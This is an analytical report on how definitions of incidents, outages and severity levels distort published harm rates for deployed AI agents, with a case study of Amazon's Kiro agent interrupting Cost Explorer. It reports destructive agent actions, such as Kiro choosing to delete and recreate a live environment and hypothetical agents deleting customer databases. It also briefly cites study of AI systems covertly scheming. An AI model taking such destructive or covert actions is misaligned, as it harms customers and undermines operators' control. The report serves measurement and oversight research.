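# How Definitions of Outage, Incident and Severity Shape Measured Harm Rates of Deployed AI Agents

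## How a failure rate is built from counts and definitions

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to run code, change files and settings, or send messages, while a plain chatbot only writes replies. Companies use agents to write and deploy software, answer customers and handle money, and the agents occasionally cause harm. A failure rate is the number of harmful events divided by the amount of use in which such events could have happened. Both numbers depend on definitions, which differ between companies, public databases and laws. A published rate can therefore be far from the rate at which agents actually do harm, and it can change from one year to the next even if the agents have not.

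The definition of "agent" above follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which notes that no agreed definition exists. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, uses a stricter definition that requires a system to do most of a task independently, choose its own tools and have write access to a computer. A customer-service bot that can look up an order but can't change anything meets Anthropic's definition but probably not the Index's. If such bots perform millions of harmless lookups a day, counting them as agents makes agents as a class look much safer.

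Much of the vocabulary for failures comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping large online services running. It began at Google in 2003, and its founder describes it in Google's *Introduction* to the subject as "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team". SRE teams accept some failures. A team with an availability target of 99.99% has an "error budget" of the remaining 0.01%, or 100 failed requests per million if it measures by requests, and can use that budget to launch new features faster. For this purpose an operator can define failure more or less as it likes, provided it keeps the same definition from month to month, but differences between operators' definitions make it hard for an outsider to compare them.

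### Numerator and exposure

The numerator of a failure rate is a count of events, so somebody has to decide what one event is. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports, for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found twelve matching entries for 2025, which together described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, because some entries covered one person and others a pattern across a whole platform. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, has one record for each advisory, malware campaign or victim event, however many victims it had. This rule is workable, but it means that two records can differ in size by orders of magnitude.

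The denominator of a failure rate is exposure, the number of opportunities for harm. Santoro (2026) explains in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* why a count is useless without it. If reported AI harms double in a year, the count alone cannot show whether systems failed more often, people reported more, detection improved, or deployment doubled.

In the chatbot study, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harmful conversations of this kind in the United States rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, a factor of 1.7. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought support about self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, a factor of three. Harm per conversation therefore fell from roughly 60% to 33%, though anyone looking only at the total would have concluded that chatbots were getting more dangerous. These estimates are rough because they extend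 OpenAI's figures to every chatbot on the market. After allowing for their own uncertainty, the researchers gave only 59% weight to the conclusion that harm per use had fallen as use rose.

An agent's exposure could be measured in runs, tool calls, code changes or hours, and the choice changes the failure rate. An agent that makes twenty tool calls per run and does harm in 1,000 of a million runs has a failure rate of 1,000 per million runs, or 50 per million tool calls. Analysts can't always choose the unit. Anthropic analyzed its outside customers' tool calls individually because it could not reliably group their requests into sessions.

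### From event to count

Between a harmful action and a published count there are several places where the event can drop out. Someone has to notice it. Someone has to declare it an incident, which here means an event that some stated rule says must go on record. It has to rank above a severity threshold, if the organisation counts only its worst incidents. An investigator has to attribute it to the agent, and not to the person who gave the instruction or the system around them both. Finally, the organisation has to disclose it. Write N for the true number of harmful events, and the reported count is:

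Reported count = N × P(notice) × P(declaration | notice) × P(high rank | declaration) × P(attribution | high rank) × P(disclosure | attribution)

The vertical bar means "given", and each probability applies only to events that have passed every earlier step. The product of the five probabilities is the capture rate, the share of events that end up in the record. If the exposure figure is correct, the reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the capture rate.

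Each probability must be conditional on the steps before it. A company may investigate its most serious incidents thoroughly and trace half of them to an agent, while tracing almost none of the small ones because nobody investigates them. An analyst who puts the attribution share for all incidents into the formula will then get the wrong answer. The steps can be reordered without changing the product, as long as the probabilities are conditioned in the new order. Mengesha and colleagues, who describe a similar funnel for public databases, put attribution second, straight after detection. They also conclude that the biases at each stage multiply.

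This reasoning comes from epidemiology, where health agencies see only some of the people who fall ill. An Australian study, *Estimating Community Incidence of Salmonella, Campylobacter, and Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infections*, calculates a "notification fraction" from four numbers: how many patients see a doctor, how many of those get tested, how often the test detects the infection, and how many positive results reach the health authorities. *The burden of legionnaires' disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* uses the same logic in reverse, multiplying by 1/x to correct for a step that a case has probability x of passing. *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011* separates under-ascertainment (patients who never contact a health service) from under-reporting (patients who do, but whose cases doctors misdiagnose or never pass on). Both problems also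 affect counts of harm from agents, because nobody finds some of the damage and engineers find and fix some without writing it up.

Here is the chain with numbers. They are an invention, chosen for easy arithmetic, and describe no real agent.

| Step | Share that passes | Events left |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions in one million runs | | 1,000 |
| Someone notices | 40% | 400 |
| Someone declares an incident | 50% | 200 |
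| The incident ranks high | 20% | 40 |
| An investigator attributes it to the agent | 50% | 20 |
| The company discloses it | 25% | 5 |

The agent does harm 1,000 times per million runs, but the published rate is 5 per million. Readers are unlikely to know that the capture rate is 0.5%, but one who did could multiply the published rate by 200 to recover the actual rate. A manager could honestly defend every line of the table, and no single step loses more than four in five events.

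Changing any one line of the table changes the reported rate, even if the agent behaves the same. Better monitoring that detects 80% of harmful actions raises the rate from 5 to 10 per million. Lowering the severity threshold so that 60% of incidents count raises it to 15, and disclosing every case raises it to 20. If the company instead decides that an action is not the agent's fault whenever a human clicked "approve", and attribution drops from 50% to 10%, the rate falls to 1. These differences can also make comparisons between companies misleading. An agent three times as harmful, at a firm that discloses 5% of its cases and otherwise matches the table, would have a reported rate of 3 per million and look safer.

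Rules do change like this in practice. Germany widened its case definition for infection with the gut bacterium *Campylobacter* in mid-2023 to accept more kinds of laboratory test, and *The disease and economic burden of notified and underestimated Campylobacter enteritis cases* gives this as one reason why notifications rose in 2024. In the United States, an amended federal order took effect on June 16, 2025, according to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator. It narrowed the range of crashes that makers of cars with driver assistance must report, though it did not change how the cars drove. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* notes that a crash no longer counts merely because the car had to be towed.

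### How leaky the real steps are

Nobody has measured the whole chain for agents. There is some evidence on single steps, most of it soft.

Under the rule in Google's *Managing Incidents*, an event is an incident if it needs a second team, if customers can see the outage, or if an hour's concentrated analysis has not solved it. If an agent deletes an internal table and one engineer restores it from a backup in twenty minutes, the deletion is harmful but does not count as an incident. People also fail to declare events that plainly meet the rule. In Great Circle's *When to declare an incident* (2026), a consultant reports that staff at one company thought they were capturing 75–80% of their incidents and handling the rest in side conversations, which the consultant considers better than most. That figure is a guess by insiders at a single firm, and it can only cover events that somebody noticed.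 The explanation for the undeclared incidents is more persuasive than the figure: declaring one takes colleagues away from their work, triggers a heavy review and raises a count that management wants to see fall.

Noticing and disclosing failures seem to be bigger problems. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected public posts on the social network X about AI systems that seemed to covertly pursue their own aims. It warns that less technical users may not realise such behaviour is worth mentioning, and that professional developers, who are well placed to spot it, often cannot share transcripts because of confidentiality.

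The chatbot study allows a crude calculation of the capture rate for a whole chain. There were an estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024, and the AI Incident Database held two matching entries, a capture rate of about one in a million. Both entries concerned suicides. Newspapers are far more likely to report a death than a bad reply that led to nothing, so the capture rate for deaths must be much higher. Because capture rates differ by kind of event, an average over all kinds will mislead anyone who applies it to one of them.

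Records can also contain false or repeated entries, which the formula leaves out. Mengesha and colleagues searched a second collection, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and got 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, three separate cases remained. A fuller formula would add a term for these entries. When that term is large, the reported count can exceed the true one.

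### Random error and bias

Suppose the company in the table publishes its rate of 5 reports per million runs with a margin of error. Chance matters a lot with so few events, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 11.7 per million. After a hundred million runs and around 500 reports, the interval would shrink to roughly 4.6 to 5.5 per million, still far below the true rate of 1,000 per million.

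The scatter that shrank is random error, which pushes a measurement up one time and down the next. *Random Error*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, contrasts it with bias, which is systematic and always pushes a measurement in the same direction. A larger sample reduces the effect of random error but does not reduce bias, because every run passes through the same counting process, which misses some failures.

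*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey run through Facebook that drew about 250,000 responses a week on whether American adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points above the official count, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. A more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people tracked the official figure well. In April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people would have been. The paper explains this with an identity in which the error is the product of three terms: the correlation between a person's answer and their chance of being in the data, a measure of how much of the population is missing, and the spread of the answers. Random sampling keeps the correlation close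 to zero. Nothing does so for incident records, because whether an event is recorded depends heavily on what sort of event it was.

Reported harms can show the trend correctly even when the level is wrong. If the capture rate stays at 0.5%, a rise from 5 to 10 reports per million means that harm has doubled. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare one year with the next. But this requires a constant capture rate, which is a demanding condition. In the vaccine surveys, the bias grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 by May, so the trend was wrong too.

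Driverless cars offer a check closer to AI. California requires companies testing them to report every collision, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those reports with the AI Incident Database. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database never recorded more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. If the database captured a steady share of collisions, the two series should rise and fall together, but their correlation was only 0.12. Some of that is chance, because a series that moves between zero and four is mostly noise. But allowing for late news coverage hardly improved the match, and several shifts in the state's record did not appear in the database.

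### Who wants the rate, and for what

Operators use failure rates to decide whether to ship a change or stop and repair. They want people to declare incidents early and often, so a broad definition suits them, and Great Circle points out that a rising count can be a healthy sign. Insurers have to price claims, so they care about losses that a real party suffered and can prove, per unit of something they can put in a contract. Public counts are a poor basis for this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, warns that public attention brings in more reports just as usage grows, which creates a spurious link between reports and usage, though it says growing underreporting probably outweighs this effect. Some insurers would rather not wait for better data. According to Santoro, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their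 exposure to AI claims.

Regulators want to learn from failures and to hold companies responsible for them, but these aims conflict. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems achieve both. Learning requires many candid reports, including reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. To hold companies responsible, regulators also need a threshold firm enough to support a fine, but the prospect of a fine discourages candour.

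Safety researchers mostly want to know what agents are disposed to do, whether or not anyone was hurt, but they define incidents differently. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, define them as events involving agent use that directly or indirectly cause harm, while Wei and Heim include near misses. If an agent tries to delete a customer database and fails because it lacks permission, Wei and Heim would count the attempt as an incident, but Ezell and colleagues would not. An insurer would have no claim to pay, and the operator might log the attempt as a success for its access controls.

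## What counts as an outage and as customer impact

When an agent deletes part of a live system, its operator has to decide separately whether a service went down and whether customers were affected. A service can be down for hours without affecting customers if nobody tries to use it. Customers can also be affected when a service answers every request promptly, if the answers are wrong.

### Measures of availability

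Availability is the share of time a service is usable or, in another common definition, the share of requests to it that succeed. Availability and response time are both service level indicators, which Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines as carefully specified numbers describing some aspect of a service. A service level objective is a target for such an indicator, for example that 99.9% of a month's requests should succeed. A service level agreement is a contract that includes such a target and under which the company owes customers something if it misses. An outage is a period in which a service is unavailable or too degraded to use by some stated measure, so the choice of indicator partly determines what counts as an outage.

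Time-based availability is uptime divided by total time. Google's *Embracing Risk* calculates that a target of 99.99% allows 52.56 minutes of downtime a year. Request-based availability is successful requests divided by all requests, and the same target gives an error budget of 100 failures per million requests. Google generally prefers to count requests because its services run all over the world and are nearly always up somewhere.

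The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a service stops completely for 13 hours in a 31-day month. Its time-based availability is 98.25%, whenever the outage happens. Its request-based availability is 99.65% if the outage falls on a holiday, when traffic is a fifth of its average, but 94.8% if it falls in a sales rush with triple the average traffic. The request-based figure is closer to what users experience, but it misses requests that never reach the server and those that people don't make because they stopped trying after seeing an error page. Automatic retries can also record hundreds of failures for one user. Google also warns that measurements at the server miss faults in the user's browser.

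Many failures are partial, and a single availability percentage can hide how serious they are. Google compares two faults in a contacts app, one where profile pictures sometimes fail to load and one where users see other people's private contacts. The leak is far worse even if both faults produce the same number of faulty responses, and Google considers it appropriate to take the whole app offline while engineers fix it. Doing so lowers availability, so an agent that leaked data while keeping the app running would score better on that measure than one whose operator shut the app down to stop the leak.

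Operators may also exclude planned downtime, as Google once did for an advertising tool whose customers worked mainly in business hours. If an agent breaks such a tool during a maintenance window and engineers repair it before the window ends, the operator records no unplanned downtime.

Availability doesn't measure whether the answers are right, either. In July 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sent customers estimated bills of up to $2.5 trillion. *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (Dina, 2026) reports that one user who had spent $0.19 the month before got an estimate of nearly $2.5 billion. AWS traced the fault to unit pricing within 90 minutes, but expected to show correct figures only by noon Pacific time the next day. A request-based measure counts a wrong bill as a success if it is delivered without an error message. Google recommends that every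 system track correctness but adds that this is usually not the site reliability engineering team's responsibility, so outage statistics are likely to leave such faults out.

All of these measures can also be applied to systems that customers don't use. Google applies request-based availability to internal data pipelines by counting the records they process correctly. If an agent breaks a tool that a company's engineers use to test software, that tool has an outage, but the company will leave it out if it counts only outages of customer-facing services.

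### Signs of customer impact

Customer impact is the effect of an event on the people who use a service. Operators rarely observe it directly, so they infer it from failed requests, complaints, lost sales and similar signs.

Figures from Amazon's retail site in March 2026 show how far signs of customer impact can diverge. Fortune (2026) reported four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports that wrong delivery times at checkout on 2 March came with about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and that an outage on 5 March led to another 6.3 million lost orders. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code, so these figures illustrate ways to measure impact but shouldn't be included in a count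 of agent failures.

On 2 March there were about 13 errors for every lost order. That ratio won't carry over to other faults, because some failed requests matter much more than others. Google's example compares a new user who can't sign up with a failed background check for new email. A raw count of failed requests weights the two equally.

Counting public complaints gives a much smaller number. Hollywood Life (2026) reported that complaints to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, reached the tens of thousands on 5 March. With 6.3 million orders lost, that is one complaint for every 60 to 630 orders. This ratio is crude because the two figures may not cover the same countries or hours. But if it is even roughly right for other services, an outage that blocks 50 people will usually produce no complaints on such a site. Subtly wrong answers from an agent would produce even fewer complaints,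 because people complain when they notice that something is broken.

A company decides when to announce trouble on its status page, so outage counts based on status pages partly reflect the company's willingness to admit outages. In October 2021, Fortune (2021) collected posts from people who were getting errors from the AWS console, one of whom noted that the official status page showed no problems.

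Lost orders are a more direct measure of financial loss, but they are always an estimate, because someone has to guess how many orders would have come in without the fault. If a shopper gives up at noon and buys the same kettle that evening, the service hasn't really lost the sale. The measure also works only for services that sell things.

Contract credits, the refunds that a company owes under a service level agreement, are documented, but they cover only customers and services with such an agreement. Google has no such agreement with the public for its search engine, so if Google Search went down for a day, the company would lose advertising revenue and damage its reputation but owe ordinary users no credits. Companies also owe credits only when service falls below a promised level, so many customers can be affected by an outage that leads to no credits.

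Support ticket counts include only customers who noticed a problem and reported it. Amazon relied on this kind of count in the best-known dispute so far over an outage involving an AI agent.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had taken down part of AWS, Amazon's cloud. The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon both uses and sells, and the affected service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro make some changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon reviewed what had gone wrong in an internal postmortem.

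Amazon answered with an unusually sharp public post that called the interruption brief and the event "extremely limited". It said the event affected a single service in one of its 39 regions, the geographic areas into which it divides its cloud. Amazon also said that computing, storage, databases and AI services kept working, and that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It attributed the event to user error, not AI.

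Much of this is compatible with what the newspaper reported. Both sides accept that Cost Explorer was interrupted in December and that Kiro was involved, and part of the dispute is over wording. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon objects to calling the unavailability of certain services an outage. By a time-based measure, Cost Explorer clearly had an outage in the affected region, but "AWS outage" suggests something much bigger. The article also notes that a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. Ranking outages by duration alone would put the two events close together, even though their reach was very different.

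"Brief" is harder to reconcile with 13 hours. In its post, Amazon disputes several points in the newspaper's story but not the duration, and it gives no other figure. Perhaps the 13 hours ran from the first fault to the final repair, and customers could use the tool for some of that time. The postmortem would presumably show whether they could, but it is internal.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether there was a second event. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been "at least two production outages" (outages of live systems). The second involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. Amazon's first response to the newspaper, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, began "In both instances, this was user error". The company added that the second event had not affected a "customer facing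 AWS service". Amazon also used the plural in a statement to The Decoder, which said it had introduced safeguards "following these events".

Its later post instead called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. In March, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* still attributed at least two incidents to AWS.

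Amazon's statements can all be literally true. If the second event hit an internal system of the retail business, for example, it was user error at Amazon that touched no customer-facing AWS service and did not affect AWS. But most readers of the first statement would have taken it to mean an internal AWS system, since there is little reason to specify "customer facing" if the event happened in another division. The senior employee's remark also suggests AWS, although "we" in that remark could mean Amazon as a whole. Amazon acknowledged the second event, so there is little doubt that it happened, but the public evidence does not establish where.

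The number of outages therefore depends on the scope of the count. It is zero if only a failure of AWS as a whole qualifies, and one if an outage means the loss of a customer-facing AWS service in at least one region. If AWS production systems of any kind count, the number is one according to Amazon and at least two according to the Financial Times. For Amazon as a whole, it is at least two on either account. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) reports "at least two outages" at AWS. Changing the scope could double a failure rate or reduce it to zero.

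### Thirteen hours, twenty minutes or six seconds

With the phrase "one of our 39 Geographic Regions", Amazon invites readers to average the damage over the whole company. The figures below show the resulting availability for December, which has 744 hours, assuming that Cost Explorer was completely unavailable for 13 hours and nothing else failed. The figure of 200 services is illustrative, since Amazon says only "hundreds".

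| What the average covers | Average downtime | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer in the affected region | 13 hours | 98.25% |
| Cost Explorer in the two regions of mainland China | 6.5 hours | 99.13% |
| Cost Explorer in 39 regions | 20 minutes | 99.955% |
| 200 services in 39 regions | 6 seconds | 99.9998% |

Against a monthly objective of 99.9%, Cost Explorer fails by a wide margin in the affected region and passes easily when averaged across all regions. The arithmetic in every row is correct. The last row estimates the share of AWS's total service time lost to the event, which might interest an investor but doesn't describe what happened to customers in the affected region, who lost 13 hours, or to customers elsewhere, who lost nothing. The average would also improve if Amazon opened a fortieth region, without any change to Kiro or Cost Explorer.

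Amazon changed its denominator during the dispute. It described the affected area as one of two regions in mainland China in its statement to The Decoder, and as one of 39 worldwide in its post. The figure of 39 is doubtful for this service, Cost Explorer, which seems to have had only about two endpoints, the network addresses to which programs send their requests. Amazon Web Services' *Billing and Payment*, a page of documentation for China, lists a single endpoint there, in the Ningxia region, and the general reference from Amazon Web Services lists just one, in the eastern United States. On that count, the failure of one endpoint is a loss of about half, not one thirty-ninth. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the machinery behind one address can be spread over many sites.

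When Amazon Web Services (2020) announced cost-management tools for its two Chinese regions, Ningxia and Beijing, it put the endpoints for both in Ningxia. If that was still true in December 2025 and the Ningxia endpoint failed, customers in Beijing would have lost the tool too. "One region" would then describe where the fault was, but not all the customers it affected. Amazon's statement may still be right, since the fault could have been in a part that served only one of the regions.

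A fairer average would weight each region by its use of the tool, so a region with a tenth of the requests would get a tenth of the weight. Only Amazon has the logs needed to do this.

### From no inquiries to no impact

Amazon wrote that the event did not have a big impact, and cited the absence of inquiries as evidence. It did not claim that the interruption had no effect on customers, and inferring that from the absence of inquiries would require several assumptions.

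It requires affected customers to have noticed the outage. Cost Explorer is a tool that people occasionally use to review up to a year of spending. Somebody who checks it every Monday would not notice a 13-hour outage on a Wednesday, so it is fair to say the outage did them no harm. Somebody who got an error did notice, but may have just come back the next day, in which case they suffered a small impact and made no inquiry.

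It also requires the people who noticed to write in. The retail outage of 5 March drew one complaint per 60 to 630 lost orders, which suggests that few people do, even when they are trying to buy something. The share is probably lower for a cost report that can wait until tomorrow. Finance teams with a deadline, or a customer whose spending was out of control that night, would have had more reason to complain, but there may have been no such customers.

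The weakest premise seems to be that complaints would have gone to Amazon. Chinese law keeps AWS from running its regions there directly. Data Center Knowledge's *AWS Announces New China Region, but AWS Isn't the Provider* quotes AWS's announcement that customers in China sign with two local companies, Sinnet in Beijing and NWCD in Ningxia, "rather than with AWS". Nordcloud's *Setting up an AWS Landing Zone in China* describes a separate ticketing system with separate staff. A customer who lost Cost Explorer in December would naturally have written to that system. Amazon did not say whether it checked with its partners before writing "we did not receive any customer inquiries", and the sentence would be true even if it hadn't. The same split affects contract credits. Under the agreement that Sinnet uses for the Beijing region, customers have no contractual remedies against the technical providers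 behind the service, and service level agreements apply only to "certain services".

Finally, the staff who read a message have to connect it with the outage. They could easily file "my cost report won't load" as a browser problem, particularly if nobody has told them the tool is down.

How much the lack of inquiries shows depends on how likely an affected customer was to send one that Amazon counted. If each had a 1% chance, independently of the others, the probability of no inquiries from 100 affected customers would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. It would take about 300 affected customers to bring that probability down to 5%, or about 30 if each had a 10% chance. The true rate is unknown, and it could be close to zero if all complaints went to a separate system, in which case the lack of inquiries would show nothing. Otherwise, it is evidence against a disruption that hit thousands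 of customers and probably supports Amazon's claim that the impact was not big, but it can't show whether a few dozen customers were affected or none.

### Whether to count by impact

There is a good case for defining outages by their effect on customers. Google advises teams to start from what users care about rather than what is easy to measure, because a badly chosen target wastes work. It notes that someone using a 99% reliable smartphone can't tell the difference between 99.99% and 99.999% service reliability. In its example of a service with $1 million in revenue, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900, so engineers should work on something else if the improvement costs more than that. The same reasoning applies to agents. An agent that repeatedly destroys and rebuilds disposable test environments is at most a nuisance, and a company that logged each case as an outage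 would have trouble finding the few outages that hurt someone.

Impact depends on circumstances as well as on the agent's behaviour. An agent that deletes the wrong environment has made the same mistake whether the environment held a cost report for one region or a hospital's patient records. A low count of harmful events fairly reflects the safety of the whole arrangement if a safeguard limited the damage, such as a rule that confines agents to test systems, but it is misleading if only luck did, because the luck may not last. In the Kiro case it is hard to tell how much was luck. According to Financial Times reporting cited in The Decoder, the agent had the same permissions as the engineer and needed no second person's approval, and Amazon conceded that the engineer's permissions were broader than expected. This suggests that the extent of the damage depended partly on whose account the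 agent was using.

Amazon seems to accept this argument internally. Its Correction of Error review process covers incidents "irrespective of customer impact". After the December event, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, though it insisted that the impact had not been big. It is reasonable for a company to review incidents broadly in private and stress customer impact in public, but outsiders see only the events that customers or journalists noticed.

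In a hypothetical example, an agent deletes the wrong environment 20 times a year, and each deletion has a 1 in 20 chance of hitting an environment that customers would miss. Internal reviewers would count 20 failures every year. A count based on customer impact would average one a year, and it would be zero in 36% of years.

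## Severity levels: how they are set and why they are disputed

A severity level is a rank that a company gives an incident so that people know how urgently to respond. Companies usually write the ranks as SEV-1, SEV-2 and so on, with SEV-1 the worst. Many also count incidents by rank afterwards. If a company counts only its SEV-1s, the rank determines whether an agent's mistake counts toward its failure rate. The people choosing the rank usually have more urgent work to do.

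### What the ranks are for

GitLab, which hosts code for software teams, uses a four-level severity scale to determine how it responds to incidents. Under its *Incident Management*, an S1 or S2 pages the engineer on call, blocks new releases and requires a review afterwards. An S1 also requires regular updates to a channel for the chief technology officer. If an S3 or S4 happens on a Saturday, engineers can leave it until Monday.

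*Understanding incident severity levels*, from Atlassian, the company that makes the project-tracking tool Jira, describes a similar arrangement with three levels. Atlassian wakes staff at night for SEV 1 and SEV 2 incidents and leaves SEV 3 incidents for working hours. It separates severity, the size of the impact, from priority, the urgency of the fix. A typo in a homepage headline is low severity but may be high priority because it makes the company look bad. A crash that affects 0.05% of users is high severity, but the fix may have to wait.

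PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting on-call engineers, has five levels. In PagerDuty's *Severity Levels*, a SEV-1 calls for a public announcement, while a SEV-5 just gets a ticket in somebody's queue. The three companies define their levels like this:

| Level | PagerDuty | GitLab | Atlassian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Critical issue that warrants public notification and liaison with executive teams" | "Very high impact on users: their customers or business outputs will be impacted"; alternatively, "probable or severe damage to the business" | "A critical incident with very high impact" |
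| 2 | "Critical system issue actively impacting many customers' ability to use the product" | "Significant impact on users: their internal operations will be disrupted"; alternatively, "possible or elevated damage to the business" | "A major incident with significant impact" |
| 3 | "Stability or minor customer-impacting issues that require immediate attention from service owners" | "Moderate impact on users: their internal operations may be hampered"; alternatively, "unlikely or mild damage to the business" | "A minor incident with low impact" |
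| 4 | "Minor issues requiring action, but not affecting customer ability to use the product" | "Low impact on users: their internal operations may be altered"; alternatively, "minimal damage to the business" | No such level |
| 5 | "Cosmetic issues or bugs, not affecting customer ability to use the product" | No such level | No such level |

Words like "significant" and "moderate" are vague, so the examples each company gives for its severity levels often matter more. At GitLab, an incident qualifies for a level if it meets either of the two conditions, so one that barely affects users can still be an S1 if it threatens the business.

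### One deleted database, several ranks

Suppose a software company's agent is clearing out old test environments and deletes a test database that one large customer was using for a demonstration. No other customer notices anything. The incident's severity level then depends on details the agent had no part in.

| What happens next | PagerDuty | GitLab | Atlassian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer had entered its own data, and nobody can recover it | SEV-3 | S1 | SEV 1 |
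| Engineers restore the data, but too late for the demonstration | SEV-3 | S2 | SEV 2 |
| The customer switches to a spare copy and carries on | SEV-4 | S4 | SEV 3 |

The ratings in the top row differ because GitLab and Atlassian both give "customer data loss" as an example of their worst level, with no minimum number of customers. PagerDuty's SEV-1 covers a vulnerability that exposes customer data but doesn't mention data loss. Its top two levels depend mostly on how many customers are affected, and a single customer, even a large one, doesn't count as "many". The deletion is therefore a SEV-3, along with other partial losses of functionality that don't affect most customers.

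In the middle row, GitLab ranks a service that is unavailable for "some customers" as S2, and Atlassian's definition of SEV 2 refers to "a subset of customers". Taken literally, a subset could be a single customer, but an engineer could reasonably object that nobody intended this reading and rank the event a level lower.

Other words are just as easy to dispute. If the customer was presenting to its own buyers, GitLab's phrase "their customers or business outputs" would make the cancelled demonstration an S1 even though the data was recovered. If a test database isn't part of "the product", PagerDuty's wording allows SEV-4 or SEV-5 in every row. An engineer who thinks of test data as disposable and an account manager who has just spoken to the customer will probably disagree about whether sample data the customer typed in for a demonstration is "customer data".

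These choices greatly affect incident counts. Suppose agents make this mistake 100 times, with 30 cases ending in permanent loss, 50 in a cancelled demonstration and 20 in a quick switch. Under the rankings in the table, a company using GitLab's or Atlassian's wording would report 30 incidents at the worst level and 80 across the worst two. A company using PagerDuty's wording would report none at either level. In practice it might report some, because PagerDuty also allows SEV-2 for any event that an employee thinks needs an incident response, and employees tend to think so when a large customer is angry.

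GitLab staff also give a near miss the severity level of the incident it would have caused, plus a "Near Miss" label. If a colleague had stopped the agent just before an unrecoverable deletion, GitLab would have recorded an S1 even though nobody was harmed. An analyst who forgot to filter on that label would count it alongside real losses.

### Guesswork and bargaining

GitLab's staff set the severity rank at the start of an incident, when they often have very little information. Adaptive Capacity Labs, a firm that studies how companies handle incidents, reports that responders can rarely tell at first whether they are facing a "rough Tuesday afternoon" or something that could destroy the business. In almost every group it studied, experienced engineers said that their view of an incident's severity could change drastically as events unfolded. In the database example, the engineer who gets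 the alert sees only that a test database is gone. The account manager, who knows about the demonstration, may not be at work yet.

More information wouldn't settle every case, because people in different jobs need different things from the rank. Fred Hebert's *Against Incident Severities and in Favor of Incident Types* makes this argument in explaining why Honeycomb, a monitoring-software company, stopped using a severity scale. A single number has to cover the impact on customers, the amount of work ahead and the departments that need to join in. People can therefore choose different ranks without being dishonest. An engineer who knows that a widespread fault has an easy fix may choose a low rank to keep other departments from slowing the work. A colleague who expects a disaster that hasn't yet affected customers may choose a high one to get help. Support staff, who hear from customers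 directly, may push for a high rank to show that the company takes the problem seriously. One of Hebert's awkward cases is an incident in which the company has exposed or lost a single customer's data, which closely resembles the case of the deleted database.

Severity levels are often negotiated. In the conference presentation *Real Talk*, Allspaw (2024) called severity "always a negotiable classification" and added that the people who define the categories often never respond to incidents. John Allspaw, who works at Adaptive Capacity Labs, himself wrote a five-level scale for the online marketplace Etsy. At the same conference, Ruppe (2024), in *What Is Incident Severity, but a Lie Agreed Upon?*, asked engineers whether they arbitrate severity during an incident. Ruppe was due to give the talk again in November 2026, which suggests that the dispute continues.

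Adaptive Capacity Labs concludes that severity levels are not objective measures of anything in practice, which seems too strong. Few people negotiating a severity level would rate a total outage as a SEV-4, so the levels must carry some information about harm. The problem is mostly at the boundaries between neighbouring levels, and a count of SEV-1s depends entirely on one of them, the boundary between SEV-1 and SEV-2.

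### Rewards for choosing a different rank

Some people have a personal reason to want an incident rated below Sev 1. In the Arrested DevOps podcast episode *Into the VOID Report with Casey Rosenthal and Courtney Nash* (2023), host Matty Stratton described teaching workshops on incident response, where participants would say that arguments about severity were their company's biggest problem. When Stratton asked how their leaders measured reliability, they said it was by the number of Sev 1s. At such a company, Stratton said, "your main job in life is to prove that it wasn't a Sev 1".

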